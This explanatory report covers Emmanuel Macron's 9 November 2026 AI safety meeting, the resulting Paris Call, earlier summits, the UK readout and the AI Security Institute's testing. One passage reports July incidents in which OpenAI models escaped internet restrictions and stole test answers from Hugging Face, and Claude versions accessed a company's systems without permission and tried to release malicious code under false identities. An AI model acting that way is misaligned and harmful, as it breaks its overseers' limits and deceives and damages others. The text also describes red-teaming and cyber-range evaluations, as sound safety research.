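# The leaders' call on AI chaired by Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026

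## What was the 9 November call, and what led to it?

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired a meeting on the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. Around 50 people took part, some at the Élysée Palace in Paris and the rest online. According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, they included heads of government, leaders of the major AI companies and researchers. The UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, joined online, and the UK government published a short account of what he had told the others. At 20:35 that evening the French presidency published a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The presidency's website also lists a separate communiqué on the meeting, next to the declaration's French version, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

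In this report, "the call" means the online part of the 9 November meeting, which Burnham joined. The Paris Call is the declaration. The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" is an earlier text that a different group of leaders published in September 2026.

### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. General-purpose models are built for many kinds of work, so the same model can write software, search the web and answer questions about medicine. As models improve, the term comes to refer to newer ones, so a rule about "frontier models" covers different systems from one year to the next.

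*Evaluation* means testing a model to find out what it can do and what harm it could cause. A tester might set a model a hacking exercise in a sealed computer system and see how much of it the model can complete. Few governments or companies object to evaluation itself, but they disagree about who should do it (the developer or an outsider), whether it must happen before release, and how much access the tester should get.

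*Incident reporting* means telling authorities or other developers when an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. Airlines report near misses in a similar way. Incident reporting only works if everyone agrees on what counts as an incident, and there is no such agreement in AI yet.

The UK document on the 9 November meeting is a *readout*, a government's own short published account of a leader's conversation, in which the government chooses what to include. For example, after Macron visited Downing Street on 3 September 2026, the UK government published *PM meeting with President Macron of France* (2026), which opens with the Prime Minister's thanks for the loan of the Bayeux Tapestry and then covers small boats in the Channel. It reports what the Prime Minister said and what "the leaders agreed", in the UK government's wording.

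### The 2025 Paris summit

In the Paris Call, the Élysée lists five earlier efforts as groundwork: the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023; the safety commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul; the G7's AI meeting at Evian; the UN Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026; and the Call for Control. The list does not include Macron's AI Action Summit of February 2025, although it also brought a similar mix of people to Paris.

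That summit was much bigger. Macron co-chaired it with the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and it ran for most of a week, with two science days, a cultural weekend and then a session for leaders, as narendramodi.in's *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) sets out. The politics went badly. The US vice-president, JD Vance, urged Europe to regulate AI lightly and warned partners against deals with "authoritarian regimes". Macron asked for more international cooperation and "smart regulation". Keir Starmer, then the UK Prime Minister, stayed away and sent the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* reported all this on the day the declaration came out without a British signature. The United States did not sign either.

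A government spokesperson explained the UK's position by saying that ministers agreed with much of the declaration, but that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with the harder questions of national security. Twenty-one months later, a British prime minister joined a meeting in Paris about security.

The 2025 summit produced a declaration that had no legal force and that the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, did not sign. It set no common rules for testing models or reporting incidents. Later that year, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, committed only in general terms to harnessing AI and mitigating its risks, according to the Council of the EU's timeline of AI summits.

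### Evian, June 2026

Macron next used the G7 summit that France hosted at Evian-les-Bains in June 2026 to bring AI executives into a formal session with the leaders. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, pointed out that the G7 had met business leaders in a formal summit session only once before in 52 years. That was at Deauville, also in France, in 2011, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited the heads of internet companies.

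At the session on 17 June Macron urged the wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar plea. He wanted an "international forum" in which countries would draw up guardrails, and said that technology companies alone should not be responsible for AI safety, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Macron also asked the United States to share cutting-edge AI, and an American broadcaster made this the headline when it ran the same report (*French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*, 2026). The German news agency DPA also treated access to advanced systems as central to the summit in *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026).

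Macron's two requests fit together, because a country without access to the strongest models can neither use nor test them. But the requests also mean that France is asking Washington for a favour and for restraint at the same time.

The Evian summit established the subject as one for heads of government, but does not seem to have given them a forum for it. In September, Altman was at the United Nations, still asking for international cooperation to set common standards.

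### The summer incidents

Between Evian and September, a UN panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first annual report. The panel argued that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative spoke mostly about adoption and economic growth, according to an analysis of the summer's AI summits by the research institute Brookings.

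The other was a run of accidents, which Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, described in an essay for *Le Grand Continent*, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around the protections meant to cut them off from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform where developers share models and data, and stole the answers to the exercise they had been given. In a second set of cases, several versions of Anthropic's model Claude, which were also supposed to have no internet access, entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

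Although the answers to an exercise are worth little, Barrot was alarmed that the models had acted outside the limits their designers set, and that this happened after both companies had promised to secure their models better. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew of every such case, which is an argument for incident reporting. The July break-in also exposes a weakness in evaluation, because testing a model in a sealed system protects nobody if the model can get out.

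### The Call for Control, 21 September 2026

Nordic leaders were the first to propose a text. In mid-September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the pace of AI development. Digi.no ran NTB's story under the headline *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* ("AI warnings have got Støre phoning abroad", 2026).

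Støre also texted the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, about the plan, and Carney agreed within ten minutes, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on St. Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. Carney had his own idea, a global "technology stability" body to help set norms.

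Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, issued the result on 21 September. The Dutch government published the same text a day later, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported it as a Dutch release from 21 countries and the European Commission, which caused some confusion about its origin. The launch version, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. It was open for others to join.

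The signatories make three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also see to it that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
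- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when models cross agreed thresholds of capability.

*Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), a report by the French agency AFP in The Jakarta Post, described this as a demand for binding measures. That is a fair reading of "mandatory", but the signatories address the demand for testing to companies and do not say who would compel them. The third request is weaker still, since a state can explore creating an institution for years without doing so.

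Stanciuc noted that the United States and China, the two countries that lead in building these models, had not signed the text, and neither had the UK, France, Japan or India. The UK's absence seemed inconsistent with Burnham's statement that same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. France's absence is harder to explain, because Macron had been talking to Carney about regulation and the Paris Call cited the text with approval seven weeks later. France may have preferred to back the meeting it was about to chair in New York.

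### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and asked for a high-level meeting on AI and international security. The Council had first discussed AI in July 2023, under the UK's presidency. For this meeting, Barrot summoned Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of the two companies whose models had caused the summer's accidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into, also spoke. *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives a French official's running order, in which Bengio was to open and Altman to follow in person, with Amodei and Delangue joining by video.

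They warned that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip out of human control, according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* also reports their warnings about biological weapons and power in too few hands. Their requests were more specific, and Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes them in some detail. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Altman also wanted fast and accurate incident reporting, along with common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for governments and technical experts to warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence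 that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding evaluation and verification systems so that states could assess frontier models for themselves.

An independent scientist and two competitors asked for much the same things, incident reporting and shared evaluation, and the Paris Call includes both. The companies' support deserves some caution, because standards that apply to everyone also bind a firm's rivals, and an executive gives up little by endorsing a rule that nobody has written yet.

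The meeting was a briefing. Barrot called it only the first stage of an effort at regulation that would take time but that he considered irreversible. Five days later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that the United States did not think global controls necessary, while China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Since the United States can veto any Security Council resolution, the Council was not going to adopt binding rules soon. Støre told Zeff and colleagues that he had heard from the American president that only beating China mattered.

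### October and the invitation to Paris

At home, Macron was treating AI as a matter of national defence. On 14 October he devoted a whole defence council to it. A defence council is a closed meeting where the president settles military and security questions with the relevant ministers and service chiefs. Its deliberations are secret, so outsiders have to judge it mainly by its subject. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, interpreted the choice of subject as putting AI on the same level as nuclear matters and space.

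The same article reports that French companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline. A president can call a defence council far more quickly than a parliament can pass a law, and an international declaration can be written more quickly than either can be done.

Three weeks later, by 6 November, the invitations had gone out. That day, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that Macron would receive European specialists, both practitioners and researchers, and people from industry at the Élysée on Monday 9 November. The event was named "Global Tech Thinkers", and the newsletter called it a *raout*, an old-fashioned term for a society reception. By that Monday, heads of government had joined as well.

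## Who took part?

The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) has the fullest list of participants. It came out at 21:00 on 9 November, 25 minutes after the Paris Call. The table combines that list with additional names from press reports and the UK readout.

| Group | Participants | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of state or government | France (chair), Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom | Emmanuel Macron, Andy Burnham |
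| Ministers | United States | Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary |
| International organisations | United Nations; OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | none |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Arthur Mensch (Mistral AI), Sam Altman (OpenAI) |
| Researchers and civil society | number unknown | Yoshua Bengio |

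The Spanish news agency EFE counted eight countries in a report published by ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). That matches the number of leaders who joined Macron, but leaves out France, the host, and the United States, which sent a minister. In all, ten governments took part.

The Élysée gave the leaders' countries but not their names. Prime ministers Mark Carney and Jonas Gahr Støre, who had worked on the Call for Control in September, presumably took part for Canada and Norway. Finland's participant was more likely its president, Alexander Stubb, than its prime minister, because Stubb launched the Call for Control with Støre. Bahrain's participant is harder to guess, since "head of state or government" could mean the king or the prime minister.

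Macron spoke of about 50 participants, but the list accounts for 19, counting one person for each organisation and company: eight leaders, Bessent, two international officials, seven executives and Bengio. Most of the other 30 or so were probably researchers and people from civil society, because those are the only groups for which the Élysée gave no total. Some may have been officials or advisers.

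The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the people and companies that signed the Paris Call, and may include a few of the missing names. Bengio signed for his research organisation, LawZero. The other civil society signatories are Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of Ifri, a French institute of international relations. Macron had invited specialists like these, so they may well have taken part.

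Some signatories may not have taken part. Three companies that signed the declaration (Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia) are missing from the Élysée's list of participants, and the declaration was open to new endorsements. Some participants also did not sign. The leaders of the UK, Japan and Sierra Leone took part, but none of their countries is on the Canadian list.

### Who was missing

*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduced Macron's post on X, which described his guests from industry as the heads of the biggest AI laboratories. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image generators, or Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, which are much smaller than those two. Google and Meta are not on the Élysée's list.

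The choice of companies makes more sense as a continuation of Macron's earlier meetings. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and the head of Hugging Face had all spoken at the Security Council in September. Mistral AI is France's leading AI developer.

Bessent represented the United States at cabinet level, which no one had done when the UN's expert panel presented its report that summer. Although he was a finance minister, he was already dealing with AI safety. In mid-September he said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks with China at AI talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo 2026, in *Scoop*). His attendance did not commit Washington to anything, and the United States did not sign the Paris Call.

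No Chinese participant appears on any of the published lists. The Élysée gave totals for the leaders and the companies, listed every country and company, and mentioned the one minister separately, so it would very likely have listed a Chinese official or company that took part. Of the researchers, it named only Bengio, so the others could have included a Chinese scientist.

The European Union also had no official representative on the list of participants, although it writes the rules that its member states share. The German agency DPA pointed this out in a report carried by Al Bayan, *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) ("Macron pushes for tighter control of AI"). The absence is surprising because the European Commission had supported the Call for Control seven weeks earlier.

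The Élysée presented the meeting as a continuation of the session with AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, but only four of the G7 leaders took part, those of France, Canada, Japan and the UK. The United States sent Bessent, and Germany and Italy are not on the list of participants. Neither is India, whose prime minister co-chaired the 2025 summit in Paris with Macron. Sierra Leone was the only African country to take part, and there were none from Latin America.

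Canada, Finland and Norway had signed the Call for Control, a Nordic initiative, and the Dutch government had published it, so these four were natural guests. Macron also brought in the UK and Japan, two large economies that had not signed it, and an American minister. Germany, which had signed in September, did not take part.

### In the room and online

Macron wrote in his post that he had brought people together "à Paris et en visio" (in Paris and by video). The next day, his office, the Élysée, wrote in *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026), a page about an annual conference on international cooperation, that the roughly fifty participants met "en visioconférence" (by videoconference). It did not mention anyone attending in person. Stanciuc also wrote that around 50 people joined by video.

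Macron's version is probably more exact. The French presidency released a photograph of the meeting, and the caption in Stanciuc's article describes a gathering at the Élysée Palace with leaders and AI executives joining by video. So some people met in person, though most of the well-known participants seem to have joined remotely.

Stanciuc reported that Altman, Amodei and Smith took part online, and Burnham joined by call, according to the UK readout. Macron is the only named person who was clearly in the room. The specialists are the most likely to have been there with him, because Intelligence Online reported on 6 November that they had been invited to the Élysée itself.

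It is not known which of the others attended in person. Mensch runs a company based in Paris and could have done so. So could any leader who was in the city for the Paris Peace Forum, which opened that day at the Palais de Chaillot.

### How Macron convened the meeting

Macron invited the specialists as part of the Global Tech Thinkers series, and the English edition of Intelligence Online called the event a briefing. This sounds like a meeting with experts, not a summit of heads of government.

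By Monday evening the Élysée was describing the meeting in more political terms. Its communiqué traces the meeting back to Evian and to other initiatives on AI safety. It lists the eight leaders first and the researchers near the end.

These were probably the same event. In both accounts, Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée on Monday 9 November, with researchers and companies present. The simplest explanation is that he invited the experts through an existing series and the leaders through his diplomatic contacts, and that the leaders then took over the event. It is unclear when the leaders agreed to come. If they accepted only in the last few days before the event, that might help explain why the group matches no existing organisation.

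Intelligence Online also described the initiative as distinct from other work under way, but it is unclear which work it meant. It may have meant the defence council that Macron devoted to AI on 14 October, which Loupia reported. A newsletter that covers intelligence services would have good reason to separate a gathering of outside experts from secret work on defence. It may instead have meant the diplomacy that had run from Evian through the Security Council. If so, the distinction no longer held by Monday, since the Élysée presented the meeting as part of that effort.

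The Élysée added a little to the confusion by including the AI meeting in its page on the Peace Forum, next to the children's summit that Macron attended there on 10 November. The AI meeting shared a date and a theme with the forum, but it took place at the Élysée, and the communiqué links it to the G7.

### Was the UK's call part of the Élysée meeting?

Other people almost certainly took part in the call with Burnham and Macron, but anyone who read only 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) could reasonably conclude that the two had spoken privately. The title suggests a conversation between two people, and Macron is the only participant besides Burnham whom the readout names.

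The best evidence that Burnham took part comes from the Élysée, which hosted the meeting. It listed the UK among the eight countries whose heads of state or government Macron had brought together "ce jour" (that day). For the UK, that could only mean Burnham.

The wording of the UK readout also suggests that more than two leaders took part. According to the readout, Burnham "joined a call chaired by President Emmanuel Macron" on artificial intelligence. A call between two people has no chair, and Downing Street usually begins its accounts of such calls by writing that the Prime Minister "spoke to" the other leader. The readout's title looks like the standard one for any call with a foreign leader, so it doesn't show that only two leaders took part.

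The times also fit. 10 Downing Street published the readout at 17:18 in London (18:18 in Paris), and the Élysée released the Paris Call more than two hours later. Burnham's part was therefore over by early evening, as one would expect if the French spent the next two hours finishing their documents. This order may help explain why the readout does not mention the Paris Call. It does not explain why the readout leaves out some participants, since Downing Street must have known about them, but readouts are selective.

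Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), published that night, also presented the UK's plans for the G20 as following Macron's meeting. This is weak evidence of a connection, because the Lebanese site may only have compared the British and French statements and drawn the same conclusion.

No document explicitly connects the call to the meeting at the Élysée. Downing Street did not mention the meeting, and the Élysée neither named Burnham nor explained how he had joined. But if the call was a separate event, Macron must have chaired two discussions of AI with Burnham that day, and neither government has mentioned a second.

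If the whole meeting was a single session, Burnham described Britain's plans to Altman, Amodei and the US Treasury Secretary as well as to Macron. His audience was smaller if he spoke in a part reserved for the leaders.

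## What did the UK Prime Minister say, according to his government?

The readout that 10 Downing Street published on 9 November is six sentences long, all with Burnham as the subject, and gives almost no detail. But most of his points refer to things the government had already said or done, so readers can work out roughly what he had in mind.

He began by thanking Macron for his work to advance international cooperation on AI. We can't infer much from this, because Downing Street's account of their September meeting also opened with thanks.

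### Cancer, dementia and unnamed risks

Burnham then spoke of harnessing AI for good, citing its potential to transform the treatment of cancer and dementia. The readout does not name a programme, but one that fits is EDITH, a breast screening trial that the Department of Health and Social Care announced in February 2025 with £11 million of funding. The plan was to enrol nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Two specialists normally read each mammogram in the UK, and the trial is meant to test whether one specialist working with AI can do the job as safely. EDITH is for finding cancer, not treating it, so "treatment" in the readout may loosely mean medicine in general.

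The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK will only get the benefits of AI if people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. A prime minister who wants AI in hospitals therefore has a practical reason to talk about its risks as well.

On risk, the readout has only Burnham's wish to remain "clear eyed". He was far more specific three weeks later, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains a transcript. Burnham told the MPs that AI which builds more capable AI without human involvement now looked much closer than it had a few months before. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous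 six months combined. He may have made similar points on Macron's call, but some of his evidence was new, since he quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute that had arrived only the day before the hearing.

### The AI Security Institute

The most concrete item in the readout is the expertise that the UK "could offer via the AI Security Institute" (AISI), a research body within the UK government that tests advanced AI models. AISI started as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became an institute at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, according to its careers page. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak for the institute.

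The AI Security Institute was originally called the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it soon after refusing to sign the 2025 Paris declaration, when there was already some controversy over whether ministers were losing interest in safety, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The science department, which ran the institute, said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

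The AI Security Institute's research stayed broader than its new name suggests. In 2026 it still listed alignment (whether AI systems behave as their makers intend) among its subjects, along with the use of AI to influence people's views. It reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. It may also receive money from the latest Budget, which included another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The paper does not give the institute's share.

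Burnham had also brought the institute closer to himself in July 2026, when he broke up the science department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Jade Leung, who had been both the institute's chief technology officer and Burnham's adviser on AI, gave up those full-time jobs at the end of September and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed the letter that Burnham read to MPs, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), in which they identify themselves as directors.

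### How AISI tests models

AISI tests leading models before and after their release. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, does part of the work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team, led by Xander Davies, tries to get models to answer questions they are supposed to refuse. The team then tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix it and reports back. In spring 2026 the team took about six hours to break through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities.

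Other tests measure what a model can do without restraints. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to every 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Over a year, tasks would become almost three times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, though AISI was not sure whether this was a new trend.

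A second finding is more directly relevant to Burnham's case for international cooperation. The AI Security Institute compared closed models, which only their developers can run or license, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on hacking tests as leading closed models that were four to seven months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If dangerous abilities reach freely available models within months, a government cannot protect its own country just by making arrangements with a few large companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the same argument in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), saying that openly distributed models made it impossible for Britain to be "an isolated island".

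On 1 December, three weeks after the call, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that AISI builds for models to attack. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, The Last Ones, which imitates the network of a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy is the hardest of these. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's older model GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the company's two Astra models did so every time they completed a run.

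Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also gave good reasons for caution. The simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI tested it with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the released version would not behave the same way for the public. Even so, models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating a much better defended one in under eight months.

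### What the UK can offer other countries

The AI Security Institute's mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks, and it was already working with several when Burnham spoke. It belongs to an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, whose other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. The network completed its first guidance on evaluating models in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

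So France, Canada, Japan and the United States, which all took part in the 9 November call, already had their own testers. The offer was probably worth more to Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone, which have no member in the network. Its value to Finland and the Netherlands was probably in between, because the EU represents them in the network.

An agreement with Canada suggests what the offer could mean in practice. Four weeks before the call, the two governments renewed a partnership under which their institutes share information about the risks and abilities of frontier models, compare evaluation methods and work together on technical standards. They also agreed to explore, but not yet to carry out, staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). AISI has had a similar agreement with its Australian counterpart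 since May.

Burnham could promise expertise but not access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on the companies' goodwill. They think this arrangement has been under threat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the lack of such powers second in its list of ten gaps in the UK's approach. This matters a good deal for tests like Zero Energy, because an outsider can hardly test a closed model without its safeguards unless the developer agrees to turn them off. A country that accepts British help therefore depends on the continued cooperation of a few companies, most of them American.

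### The G20 and "international AI standards"

Burnham outlined to the others on the call "how AI would be at the top of the agenda" when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. He told the Liaison Committee that he had first made this promise in September, and Narayan had repeated it in his October speech. "Outlined how" implies some explanation, which the readout does not include, so the others on the call may have heard more about the plan than the public did.

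"Standards" can mean anything from a shared checklist to a binding rule. The best guide to what Burnham meant is a paper that AISI published on 12 October to follow up his speech at the United Nations. In that speech, he committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI believes that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that some risks now appear while a model is still in development. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, described the paper as technical guidance on problems that arise during training and evaluation. A check just before release would come too late for some of these problems.

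The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants to work out best practice with the developers first, which could later feed into formal technical standards. AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements", according to its paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). This is much softer than the Call for Control, whose signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, which may help explain why the UK did not sign it. It is also easier for the United States to accept. The US said in September that it saw no need for global controls, yet its own technical body for AI standards is one of AISI's partners.

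Nothing in the readout suggests that Burnham proposed binding international rules on 9 November. Narayan had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", but he was talking about protecting the British public.

### What the readout leaves out

The readout does not report a reply from Macron or from anyone else, and it does not record an agreement.

Governments' readouts often include what the other leader said and what was agreed. The Canadian Prime Minister's readout of an earlier conversation between Carney and Macron covered what each leader had said and listed subjects, including AI, on which the two had committed to work with other countries. After Macron's visit in September, Downing Street wrote that "the leaders agreed". It probably would have used the same phrase in November if Burnham had agreed to something he wanted people to know about. But a call with so many participants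 may not have left much room for agreements between two of them.

The readout also omits the Paris Call, probably because France had not released it yet and one government would not normally announce another's text in advance. Neither that timing nor the readout explains why the UK did not sign it.

Burnham's office also did not mention children in its account of the call, although Macron turned to protecting them the next day. Burnham would have had something to say about this, because his government had announced a ban on social media for under-16s. Either the subject did not come up while he was on the call, or his office left it out.

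A readout is good evidence of what a government wants others to believe its leader said. This one is probably also accurate in what it includes, since other governments and several companies were listening and could have contradicted an invention. The G20 promise and the interest in standards match what ministers had been saying for weeks. The readout is almost no evidence of what Burnham didn't say, because the government could leave out anything it liked. It also doesn't show how long he spoke, which points he emphasised or how the others reacted. It doesn't quote him, so even the phrase "clear eyed" may be an official's.

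A summary of this kind can leave out a lot, as the transcript from the Liaison Committee shows. Byrne, one of the MPs asking questions, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the leading companies would really go along with the government's principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them directly, and that even they were becoming worried about the pace. Altman and Amodei were both at the 9 November meeting, and somebody may well have asked them the same question there.

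## What did the participants agree?

The participants agreed on the Paris Call, a declaration of fewer than a thousand words. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry published on 10 November under a slightly different title. The signatories begin by describing AI as a source of economic, scientific and social progress, and say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". They also argue that frontier models cross borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

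The signatories then name three areas of consensus from the day's discussions. They want a regulatory framework that is clear, understandable and predictable. They want quick results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. And they consider rigorous evaluation standards absolutely necessary.

The participants' promises are in the three commitments that follow this consensus, and those commitments omit parts of it. None is about drafting regulation together, and none contains the word "verification". Leaving out verification is significant because it means checking that companies and countries do what they promised. The word may have been a late addition to the consensus. The Canadian Prime Minister's version, which has a publication time almost an hour before the Élysée's, mentions only transparency, incident reporting and risk management.

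### Testing and publishing

The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They want to build it on existing ones and support it with shared technical standards, tools and methods that keep pace with the models. They are especially worried about people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also mention the risk of models acting more and more independently or pursuing aims their makers did not intend, up to and including a loss of control.

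The signatories look to the international network of government testers, which includes AISI, for the technical work. They think the network can make methods and results easier to compare, and give countries in different regions access to them. That access would matter most to signatories outside the network, such as Bahrain and Sierra Leone.

The document's most specific promise is that the signatories will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a shared repository that anyone can use. The repository could contain red-teaming protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and stress test results.

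A standard format would be valuable because developers test their models in different ways, which makes it hard to tell from their reports which model is more dangerous. But the signatories do not define "non-sensitive" or decide who applies the label. If developers apply it themselves, they could withhold the results outsiders most want to see, such as how much a model helps someone trying to make a weapon, though there can be good reasons to keep those secret. The signatories also don't name anyone to run the repository or pay for it.

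### Responsibility

The commitment on responsibility has the toughest language in the Paris Call and the most qualifications. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation by third parties.

However, the standards are the ones those national authorities have set or recognised, so the promise is only as strict as each country's own rules. In a country without such standards, there is nothing to comply with. This may have made the text easier for the British government to accept, since AISI was not asking for mandatory requirements either.

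Governments also recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage in another country. They want to protect the people affected and give AI companies legal certainty.

Developers have the longest list. They promise to:

- disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and what risks are known;
- support testing by qualified independent evaluators, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
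- set up fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use;
- work on a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

The promise on independent testing is weak. Besides meeting the condition about proportion, the testing only has to be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that now gives outside evaluators a week with a new model could continue to do so. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the earlier line about strict compliance, where the signatories mention third-party evaluation without these conditions.

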